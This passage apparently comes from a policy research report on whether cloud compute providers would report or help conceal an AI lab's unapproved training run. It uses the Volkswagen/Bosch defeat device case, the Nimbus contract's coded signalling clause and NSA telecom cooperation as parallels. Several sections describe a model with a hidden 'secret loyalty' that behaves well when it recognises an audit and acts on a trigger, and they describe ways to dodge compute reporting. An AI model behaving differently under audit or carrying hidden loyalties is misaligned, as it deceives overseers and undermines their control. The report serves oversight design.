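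Regulators could also use the method that exposed the auditors and look for reports that cluster just below a limit. A provider could easily understate a figure. In Heim and colleagues' example of a run that just reaches 10^26 operations, recording 30% utilisation instead of 34% would reduce the total to 0.88 × 10^26, below the reporting threshold. But clustering would be harder to detect in this case, because Duflo and colleagues had more than a thousand readings from the factories under the usual system, and there are far fewer frontier training runs. Some labs may also plan their runs to stay below the limit, which is legal.

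The biggest difference between the two kinds of supervisor is what they sell. An auditor sells reports, which are of little use to clients if nobody trusts its signature, and Andersen lost its business within months. A provider sells computing power, and its chips work just as well after a scandal, so many customers would keep renting them while chips are scarce. A lab with something to hide might even prefer a provider that had falsified records before.

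## Bosch and the Volkswagen emissions software

The German engineering company Bosch supplied the engine computers for Volkswagen's diesel cars. Like a cloud provider, Bosch sold something its customers needed whether or not anyone trusted Bosch's reports. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies over the scheme, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, according to the US Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

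Car owners and the state of California accused Bosch of writing the software, knowing what it was for, and helping to hide it. Bosch denied wrongdoing and settled both cases before trial. Bosch's alleged role is probably the closest industrial parallel to a provider helping a lab conceal a breach, but much of the evidence about Bosch comes from its opponents' lawyers.

### How the software worked

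An engine control unit is a computer that reads a car's sensors and runs the engine and its pollution controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Abatement, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how Bosch and Volkswagen divided the work on Bosch's unit, the EDC17. Bosch programmed the software to each carmaker's requirements. The software had many adjustable settings, such as the temperature at which a function switches on. Engineers call choosing these values calibration, and the carmaker could do it itself.

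Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, where the wheels turn but nobody needs to steer. Hummel (2019) reported that the software used the angle of the steering wheel to judge whether the car was on a test bench. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease.

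US rules let a car adjust its pollution controls in some conditions, but the carmaker must disclose every feature that does so. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device" unless it meets one of four exceptions. The legality of such software therefore depended partly on the carmaker's settings and its disclosures to the regulator. A compute provider could face similar uncertainty, because it can see a training run without knowing whether the lab's board approved it.

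### What Bosch knew and when

The most detailed account is Lieff Cabraser's *Amended Consolidated Consumer Class Action Complaint* (2016), which the car owners' lawyers based largely on internal emails and letters. The lawyers chose the passages that helped their case, and no trial tested their reading of them.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Volkswagen staff tell Bosch that the US paperwork will omit the function | Alleged by the owners' lawyers |
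| 2007 | Bosch warns Volkswagen that using the software to beat US tests would be illegal | Reported, and cited in a Michigan lawsuit |
| June 2008 | Bosch asks Volkswagen to cover its legal risk | Alleged by the owners' lawyers |
| From 2008 | Bosch delivers about 17 million control devices to various carmakers, some with illegal software | Stated by German prosecutors, whose fine Bosch accepted |
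| May 2014 | Both chief executives attend a meeting at which the function comes up | Alleged by the owners' lawyers |
| September 2015 | Volkswagen admits the cheating | Admitted |

The companies called the function the "akustikfunktion", or acoustic function. According to Carsales, the Michigan lawsuit relied heavily on evidence of the 2007 warning. California also alleged that Bosch agreed to remove references to the illegal features from its software documentation.

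The letter of 2 June 2008 is the strongest evidence that people at Bosch understood the problem. In it, Bosch asked Volkswagen for an indemnity, a promise to cover any legal liability arising from the software. The lawyers quote Bosch as calling the intended use a "defeat device" prohibited by US law. DW's *Bosch implicated in VW cheating* (2016) reported that Bosch also warned that cars sold in the United States could lose their certification. Two people signed for Bosch, but Volkswagen's signature lines were left blank. A Volkswagen employee replied by complaining that Bosch had involved "the lawyers".

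If that account is accurate, some people at Bosch recognised the illegality more than seven years before Volkswagen's admission. They objected and sought an indemnity, which Volkswagen apparently refused, but they kept supplying the software. The letter does not prove that Bosch's top leaders agreed to keep the scheme secret. The indemnity would have protected Bosch if the scheme came out, not rewarded it for hiding the scheme.

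As evidence about the companies' leaders, the lawyers rely on notes of a meeting at Volkswagen's headquarters on 28 May 2014. Bosch's chief executive, Volkmar Denner, and Volkswagen's, Martin Winterkorn, attended, and the notes mention the "akustikfunktion". The chief executives may have known what the name meant, or they may have heard only an innocuous technical term that nobody explained.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than the lawyers suggest. They list at least six contacts between Bosch and US regulators in which Bosch did not mention the defeat device, but several concerned fuel pumps, wiring faults or sensors. They also cite a 2009 memo in which Bosch's California lobbyist advised that any car lent to the state's Air Resources Board should be able to withstand laboratory testing. The memo is poor evidence of concealment, because a car with a defeat device was built to pass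 laboratory tests.

Bosch called the accusation that it knowingly took part "wild and unfounded", according to Gardner Business Media's *Revised Lawsuit Details Bosch's Alleged Role in VW Diesel Cheating*. It maintained that carmakers were responsible for how they used its software (Fortune, 2016).

In May 2019, German prosecutors fined Bosch for negligently failing in its supervisory duties, which falls short of collusion. Bosch did not contest the fine. This ended the prosecutors' case against the company, but investigations of individual employees were still open at the time, according to Autovista24's *Bosch fined €90 million over emissions cheating* (2019).

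### What Bosch paid

In 2017 Bosch agreed to pay $327.5 million to settle claims over Volkswagen's cars. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of the Bosch Class Action Settlement* (2017) gave most owners of the smaller-engined cars $350 each. Bosch's US settlements, including payments to Fiat Chrysler owners and other states, came to more than $400 million by 2022, when it agreed to pay California another $25 million, according to Claims Journal's *Bosch Agrees to Pay $25M to Settle California Diesel Emissions Probe* (2022). A German fine of €90 million, or about $100 million, brings the total to roughly $525 million.

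Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties alone, and Claims Journal puts the scandal's total cost to the company at more than $30 billion. Bosch's total was less than 2% of that $30 billion, even including the Fiat Chrysler cases. Volkswagen paid California about $687 million, judging by the California Air Resources Board's *California to Receive $153M in Final Settlement with Volkswagen*, which is 27 times what Bosch paid the state. Hummel says Volkswagen bore a larger share of the penalties because carmakers, not suppliers, must certify that cars meet the rules.

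Most of the German fine only took back what Bosch had gained. Of the €90 million, €88 million was the estimated economic benefit to Bosch and €2 million was the penalty, according to *Germany fines Bosch over 'dieselgate' role* (2019). Spread over 17 million devices, the penalty was about 12 cents each. A company that gains €88 million by breaking a rule, and pays €90 million if caught, comes out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 98%. A fine of this kind would do little to deter a deliberate scheme, though prosecutors may not have been trying to deter one, since they were punishing negligence.

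The business at risk was much larger. Bosch sells Volkswagen billions of dollars' worth of parts, according to Green Car Reports. Suppose, for illustration, that Bosch sold Volkswagen $2 billion of parts a year and kept 5% as profit. Bosch would have earned about $725 million between the June 2008 letter and Volkswagen's admission, more than the total it later paid. Under the earlier condition for when reporting is worthwhile, the contract's value would then outweigh the penalty even if exposure were certain.

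That calculation assumes Volkswagen would have dropped Bosch completely, which would have been difficult. A New York Times report copied by News Sniffer stated that nobody inside Volkswagen knew how to write the software. Bosch might therefore have kept most of its other orders even if it had refused this job. It also could not have known in 2008 how small its penalties would be.

Continental, another supplier, failed in the same way. In April 2024 prosecutors in Hanover fined it €100 million for a negligent breach of supervisory duties over engine control units and their software (Continental, 2024). Like Bosch, Continental accepted the fine.

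### Why a supplier might stay quiet

Dividing responsibility with its customer gave Bosch an excuse as well as a legal defence. California alleged that Bosch knew its software would probably be used illegally, but believed it couldn't be held liable as long as the customer was responsible for the final settings. This belief was risky because California law also prohibits helping someone sell uncertified cars. A compute provider could similarly reason that it only rents out chips and that the lab alone is responsible for what it trains. It would have a better case than Bosch, since it normally doesn't help write the lab's code.

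Confidentiality also kept information from regulators. According to the owners' lawyers, a manager at Audi, a Volkswagen brand, worried in May 2008 that one of the group's US representatives was telling regulators too much, and he asked to discuss the matter with Bosch by telephone or in private. In July 2009, six years before the fraud came out, a Volkswagen employee in America wrote that the Air Resources Board had asked whether there was a problem getting Bosch to disclose its strategy. The board apparently never got a full answer.

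Bosch also had a wider commercial interest in diesel. It was promoting "clean diesel" to American carmakers and drivers, and in April 2009 it held a two-day event in Sacramento with a Volkswagen Jetta as a demonstration car. Exposing Volkswagen would have damaged that campaign. Cloud providers that resell a lab's models have a similar interest in the lab's reputation.

Reporting a customer's wrongdoing becomes harder the longer a supplier waits. In June 2008 Bosch could have warned regulators before most of the US cars were on the road. By 2014 a report would have exposed Bosch's own years of silence as well as Volkswagen's fraud. A compute provider that ignores one unapproved run would face the same problem when it noticed another.

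In the parallel case of Fiat Chrysler, California alleged that some Bosch employees told colleagues, managers and the carmaker that certain functions were illegal or had to be disclosed. Bosch continued to supply the software anyway. If this is true, internal objections were not enough to stop Bosch without a way to reach a regulator.

However, nobody had appointed Bosch to supervise Volkswagen, so Bosch's silence is only a rough guide to how a provider with a legal duty to report would behave. The California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* created such a duty for Bosch in 2022, though Bosch expressly denied liability in it. If Bosch concludes that a carmaker has used or will use one of Bosch's diesel products as a defeat device, it must notify the state within 30 days. When Bosch has a concern about a carmaker's request, at least two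 experienced employees must approve the work before anyone completes it.

The settlement also treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge for several of its prohibitions, so Bosch cannot safely avoid asking what a feature is for. Similar wording would help with a compute provider that suspects a breach and prefers not to look. But Bosch must notify the state only when it "concludes" that the carmaker is breaking the law, and under a similar rule a provider determined to help a lab could avoid reaching that conclusion.

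### How the fraud came out

The exposure began with researchers outside both companies. In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The software did not detect test conditions on these trips, so it left the pollution controls turned down. In May 2014 the researchers published results showing that two Volkswagen models emitted nitrogen oxides far above the legal limit.

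After the measurement, the US Environmental Protection Agency and California's Air Resources Board began to investigate, and Volkswagen told them that the results were anomalous and fixable, according to Girard Gibbs' *Class Action Complaint* (2015). The company recalled cars for a software update, but further tests by the Air Resources Board still found high emissions. The two regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for the following year until it explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, and the number of affected cars soon reached about 11 million worldwide, according to Barfield's *'Dieselgate' drags on for VW and Bosch with new payouts* (2017).

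Volkswagen held out for 16 months after the researchers published, so the regulators' power to keep its new cars off the market was probably as important as the measurement. A regulator that found an unexplained training run would need a similar power, such as being able to delay the release of the lab's next model.

### Measuring a training run from outside

The road tests worked because the researchers measured nitrogen oxide emissions, which the law limited. A car that emits too much breaks the rule, whatever its maker's records show. But the easiest thing to measure about a training run from outside is its electricity use, which hardly any training rule limits.

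Power use at least gives a sense of scale. Colossus 1 has roughly 1.4 kilowatts of power capacity per chip. At that rate, the 60,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 80 megawatts for three months. An electricity company would certainly notice that load at a supposedly empty site, but the load would look normal at a lab's main cluster.

Data centres are also harder to inspect than Volkswagen's cars were. Anyone could buy or borrow a Jetta, and half a million cars with the same kinds of software were available. An inspector needs the operator's permission to attach a meter inside a data centre, and a large run may happen only once. A provider that wanted to help the lab could refuse access or show the inspector a different part of the building.

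The finished model is easier for outsiders to examine than the training run. A model with a secret loyalty might behave well whenever it recognised an audit, much as the cars ran cleanly on the test rollers. Researchers could compare its behaviour in audits with its behaviour in ordinary use, which would be the equivalent of a road test. But Volkswagen's cars polluted on everyday journeys, whereas a secretly loyal model might act on its loyalty only rarely or after a particular trigger, so researchers could observe it for months without seeing anything wrong.

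For the run itself, the nearest equivalent to the road tests would be an inspector comparing readings from independent meters with the board's list of approved runs. An unexplained difference would give the regulator a reason to demand the lab's records, as the road tests did with Volkswagen. This comparison would still miss a loyalty planted during an approved run.

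## Google, Amazon and Israel's Nimbus cloud contract

If the car owners' lawyers are right, Bosch objected to Volkswagen's plan and then kept quiet about it for years, but a provider could also promise its help before there is anything to hide. In October 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Google and Amazon had made such a promise to the Israeli government. Their cloud contract, Project Nimbus, allegedly required them to send Israel a coded warning whenever a foreign authority obtained Israeli data and ordered the companies to keep that secret.

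Both companies deny evading the law, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims. In a second case from the same autumn, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Neither case concerns the training of AI models, but both show how a cloud provider may behave when an important customer's wishes conflict with an outside rule.

### The reported signalling clause

Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion contract in 2021. It allows Israeli ministries, security services and military units to move their data to the two companies' clouds. The fullest account of its terms is an article by +972 Magazine, one of the Guardian's partners, and The Wire republished it. The article is based on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations.

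According to this account, Israeli officials feared that a foreign court would order Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data, perhaps for an investigation into human rights abuses. US law enforcement agencies can demand data from an American cloud company even if it stores the data abroad. Such orders often forbid the company to tell its customer about the demand.

The contract reportedly got round this with small payments, which it called "special compensation". Within 24 hours of handing over data under a secrecy order, a company would send Israel a four-digit sum in shekels, consisting of the dialling code of the country concerned followed by zeros. The United States (+1) would be 1,000 shekels and Italy (+39) would be 3,900. If the company decided it could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

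At that exchange rate, 1,000 shekels is about $300, which an accountant would hardly notice in a contract of this size. Unlike the side payments in Tirole's model, this money would go from the provider to the customer. It would serve only as a message, and the provider's reward would be the contract.

The signal would come too late to stop the handover, but the customer would learn from it that somebody was investigating. A regulator could, for example, secretly obtain a provider's records of an AI lab's usage to compare them with the lab's own list of training runs. If the lab's chief executive heard about it within a day, he could delete logs or agree on a story with his staff before anyone questioned them.

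Israel would have trouble enforcing such a clause, because it could detect a skipped payment only if it learned of the order in some other way. Google and Amazon could therefore have signed the clause without intending to honour it. Neither company answered when the reporters asked whether it had ever used the code.

### The denials and Google's own documents

Amazon said it had no processes to "circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong". Israel's Finance Ministry called it baseless to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law.

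All three denied illegal conduct, but none said in these replies that the contract lacked the clause. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and the ministry said the agreements were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check the report or the denials against the contract.

Lawyers who spoke to the Guardian disagreed about whether the arrangement was legal. Some, including former US prosecutors, thought the coded messages could violate a duty to keep a subpoena secret. Others called the arrangement a clever workaround that might obey the letter of the law but not its spirit. According to the leaked documents, Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law.

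Internal Google documents support part of the account. *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), published by The Intercept five months earlier, quotes one internal report from before Google won the contract and another from afterwards. Google would have to tell Israel as early as possible about any legal scrutiny abroad, and to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests". It also had to consult Israel before answering law enforcement requests, and sometimes get its approval. According to one of the reports, this "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law".

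The quoted passages do not mention coded payments. Resisting a demand in court is lawful, and many customers would want their provider to do it. But the passages come from Google's files, not the ministry's, so the claim that Google accepted some duty to warn Israel does not depend on a single leak.

As of November 2026, no court or parliament appears to have examined the signalling clause. The known legal claims against Google over its work for Israel concern other matters. One is a dismissed engineer's case in a UK employment tribunal, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. Google disputes the engineer's account.

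### A customer the provider may not suspend

The Nimbus contract reportedly forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

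Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. But The Intercept (2024) found, from contract documents and a company email, that the contract uses "adjusted" terms drafted with the Israeli government. According to an internal Google report, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favour. Israel could also extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

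Google's managers knew about many of these limits in advance. The first internal report warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and noted that the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, would personally approve the bid knowing the risks. It also estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

A provider bound by a Nimbus-style clause could not act as the enforcer that Heim and colleagues describe, because it would have given up the choice to suspend a lab when it signed, whatever it later discovered. Even a heavily indebted provider like CoreWeave could still make that choice.

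### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft supplied Israel's military under separate contracts, which left it free to enforce its terms. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

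Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military that year, after press reports worried its employees and the public. It hired an outside firm, interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. In August it opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, because the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations".

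On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Smith (2025), told employees that the company had searched its own business records, including financial statements, emails and messages. It had not opened the ministry's files, because it does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

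Two days earlier the Dutch economy minister, Karremans (2025), had answered questions from members of parliament about the same recordings. He said he could not judge whether Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands held them, although a newspaper had more information about the centre's contents than his government did.

Microsoft had access to its own business records in both May and September, but in September it had a specific allegation to check. It may also have searched harder once the story was public. The records helped confirm a breach that Microsoft had not found by itself. A provider that monitors a lab could similarly miss a breach if nobody told it which runs the lab's board had approved.

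The case is weaker evidence that a provider would report a customer on its own initiative. The allegations were already public by September, so Microsoft could not have avoided a scandal by staying silent. It also gave up only part of the business, disabling specified services to one unit while continuing to provide cybersecurity to Israel. Activists say Microsoft still has other contracts with the country, according to Truthout's *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*.

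Microsoft also acted too late to keep the recordings. The Guardian's sources, cited by GeekWire, said the unit moved its data out in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft announced its decision 50 days after the Guardian's story. The recordings reportedly filled thousands of terabytes, whereas an AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision. A lab could copy such a model to another cloud long before a review like Microsoft's finished. A provider that suspects a breach may therefore need to preserve the evidence before investigating.

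### What providers learn from their customers

A provider can learn what a customer is doing from the customer's staff, without reading the customer's data. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024, for use with Amazon's facial recognition service. The department had told Amazon its plans, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*. Israeli soldiers had also worked from Amazon's offices in Tel Aviv while exploring other uses of facial recognition.

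Amazon replied that it could not see customers' workloads and that the visits were routine. Biometric Update notes that the findings do not establish that Amazon broke its policies or that the surveillance was unlawful. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians*, Israel reportedly used the software early in the war to look for hostages as well as to identify suspects.

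Amazon's statement may be accurate and still omit what its staff heard in meetings. Requests for technical support can reveal as much. A former Google employee alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that in July 2024 Google's cloud staff answered a request from an Israeli military email address for help detecting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial images. Kıbrıs Manşet's *Eski çalışanı, Google'ı İsrailli bir şirkete destek vererek yapay zeka ilkelerinin ihlaliyle* reports this, citing the Washington Post. Google says it gave a standard reply to a general question and no further technical help.

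Someone investigating a provider's part in a hidden training run should therefore read the provider's emails and support requests, as Microsoft's review did, even if the provider never had access to the lab's code. The emails might also help distinguish collusion from negligence, since they could show that an account manager knew about the run and told his superiors.

A provider can also keep such knowledge within a small group. According to Google's internal reports, Nimbus involved a "Classified Team" of employees with Israeli security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of Google. Such secrecy is normal in defence work, but if a lab and its provider copied it, the provider's compliance staff could truthfully say they knew nothing.

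### Would a lab get the same terms?

Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. When Microsoft later enforced its terms, the customer reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon. A Google employee had also warned colleagues that the defence ministry might turn to Amazon if Google did not give it more access to AI tools, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*. If these reports are correct, customers already favour the more lenient provider, and an AI lab with several suppliers could do the same.

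A leading lab can offer at least as much money as Israel. Even under the May 2026 terms, Anthropic would pay SpaceX slightly more each month than the headline value of the whole Nimbus contract. But Israel is a state, and Nimbus is governed exclusively by its law. A lab's leaders could hardly sue a provider for failing to help them hide a breach, because courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to break the law. They would have to rely on the promise of future orders instead.

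A lab's leaders could get much of the same help from clauses that look innocent. The lab might ask for immediate notice of any government inquiry, a right to review the provider's reply, and a long warning before any suspension of service. Each clause has a legitimate purpose, because a customer may want to contest a demand for its data or keep its service running. The provider's leaders could agree to all of them without anyone mentioning a breach. Years later, an employee of the provider might warn the lab about an investigation and believe he was only following the contract. The arrangement would be collusion only if the leaders of both companies understood that the clauses would help to conceal a breach.

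A written clause is risky for the conspirators because it leaves evidence. Lawyers and managers on both sides must read it, and any of them could keep a copy. A regulator could ask to see the entire contract, including side letters, before relying on the provider's reports. It could also insist that its secrecy orders override any duty to notify the customer.

### Discovery through leaks

Reporters revealed the signalling clause more than four years after the Nimbus contract was signed. They learned of it from the customer's files, and in Microsoft's case too, the crucial information came partly from outside the provider. If a lab and its provider hid a training run, the lab's staff might therefore be more likely than the provider's to reveal it, since they would know what the run was for.

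Employees at the providers also put pressure on their companies. Google dismissed more than 50 people who had protested against Nimbus, for what it called disruptive behaviour. It had also banned employees for life from disparaging the company, but in November 2026 it told its UK staff that it would not enforce the ban against people who criticise it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

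Many people had a reason to leak in these cases. The contracts involved several government bodies, and the war in Gaza gave some people who knew about them a strong moral motive to speak. A secret loyalty, however, might be known to only a handful of people, all of whom expect to benefit from it. The public learns of secret terms only when somebody leaks them, so the lack of reports of a similar clause between a lab and its provider is weak evidence that none exists.

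## Government pressure on a lab and its suppliers

Israel pressed Google and Amazon as a customer, but a government can also press companies it regulates. Suppose a president wants a lab to train a model that is secretly loyal to him, and wants the lab's compute provider to leave the training run out of its records. If the leaders of both companies agreed, they would be colluding, even though the idea came from outside. They would also have less to fear from the prosecutors and regulators who normally punish false records, because those officials would work for the president.

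There appears to be no documented case of a government asking for this. The closest precedent for secret cooperation is the help American telephone companies gave the government with surveillance after 2001. The Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how a government can pressure a lab through its suppliers.

### The telephone companies and the NSA

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some of Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders the law normally required. The agency also gathered records of who called whom inside the United States. It needed the telephone companies' help because they owned the cables and kept the billing records.

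AT&T cooperated with the NSA's wiretapping programme. Mark Klein, a technician in its San Francisco office, learned in 2003 that a device was copying internet traffic from the company's fibre-optic cables into a locked room that only staff with NSA clearance could enter. He retired the next year and kept some of the wiring documents. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Klein took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, which sued AT&T in January 2006, more than four years after the programme began.

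USA Today reported in May 2006 that Qwest, which served much of the western United States, had refused to give call records to the National Security Agency. A lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said Nacchio had refused because the agency had no warrant. While defending himself against insider trading charges, Nacchio also claimed that the government had punished Qwest by denying it contracts. A jury convicted him in 2007, and no court established whether his claim was true.

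Qwest's refusal at least kept the company from handing over its own customers' records. A cloud provider that refused to hide a training run would achieve less, because the lab could take the run to a more willing provider.

The government asked the judge to dismiss the case against AT&T, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. He declined, and customers brought dozens of similar suits against the carriers. Congress then ended nearly all of them with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The law required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the programme and officials had determined it was lawful. This applied even if the programme was unlawful. The judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

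Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had trusted written assurances during an emergency, and that secrecy now prevented them from showing those assurances in court. Opponents replied that the law already protected any carrier with a proper certificate from the attorney general, so only carriers without one needed immunity. Both arguments have some force. It is hard to expect a telephone company to reject the attorney general's reading of the law, but if companies can always rely on his assurance, they don't act as a check on him.

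### What immunity does to the incentive to report

In the condition for when reporting pays, a secrecy order lowers the chance of exposure, p, and immunity lowers the penalty, F.

In the earlier example, a provider with no shares in the lab gains $500 million by staying silent and $600 million by reporting, including $400 million from avoiding the expected penalty. Suppose fines and damages make up half of that penalty and lost customers the other half. The table shows what happens as the government removes each reason to report.

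| Change, added to those above it | Value of reporting | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | $500 million |
| Immunity from fines and damages | $400 million | $500 million |
| Secrecy halves the chance of exposure to 5% | $300 million | $500 million |
| The government pays no reward for reporting | $100 million | $500 million |
| Reporting costs the provider $300 million in profit on government contracts | −$200 million | $500 million |

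Immunity alone is enough to reverse the provider's decision. A secrecy order can also make reporting a crime, so fear of prison, which might have led an executive to report, would instead keep them silent.

The telephone companies could not have known in 2001 that Congress would protect them seven years later, but a compute provider's lawyers can now point to that precedent. If they thought there was an even chance of similar protection, they would count only half of the possible fines and damages. One of the laws in the AT&T litigation, for example, set minimum damages of $1,000 for each person harmed, or $10 billion for ten million customers.

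Unlike the telephone companies, which handed over their customers' data, a provider hiding a training run would be falsifying or withholding its own records. No surveillance law clearly allows an official to order that. But labs already make special models for government use, so an official could describe an unrecorded run as a classified defence project. The provider's leaders might believe this, and their staff would have little chance of checking it.

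### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic had supplied AI to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its Pentagon contract terms always prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these terms led to a public dispute.

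In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so other labs faced the same demand.

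On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

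Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns.

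The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI signed its own agreement that week and claimed that it respected the same two limits, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not deserve the supply chain risk label, according to Gold's *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

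The dispute was only about what the military could do with a finished model. Nobody alleged that the Pentagon had asked for a hidden training run or that any provider had concealed one. The dispute is relevant here because it shows how much pressure a government can apply and how companies respond.

### What the cloud providers did

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have cut Anthropic off from its computing power, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military and renting chips to a lab is a commercial activity. The government could have done this with enough influence over the lab's suppliers, even without any authority over the lab itself.

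The formal notices Anthropic received on 4 March were narrower. Amodei said they restricted the use of Claude only "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War", the administration's name for the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company told CNN it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and continue working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

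Amazon and Google reportedly took the same position, keeping Claude on their clouds for work that did not involve the Pentagon. Trade associations whose members include both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

The government later accepted much of this reading. According to Mondaq, government lawyers said that military contractors could still use Claude commercially and in other federal work. Mondaq reported after the August ruling that the lawyers had also conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. By May, SpaceX, a major military contractor, had leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

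The providers resisted the broadest demand, but doing so was fairly easy. They could read the designation and publish their objections, and dropping Anthropic would have cost them a large customer and part of the value of their shares in it. They gave up only the Pentagon's use of Claude. If a government secretly offered a lab a large contract in return for a model loyal to the president, the providers' shares in the lab might rise in value, and that same financial interest would then discourage them from objecting.

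### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September.

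| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage and subversion | Yes, because training restrictions into Claude "manipulated" the product, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
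| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |
| Result | The court cancelled the designation | The designation stands |

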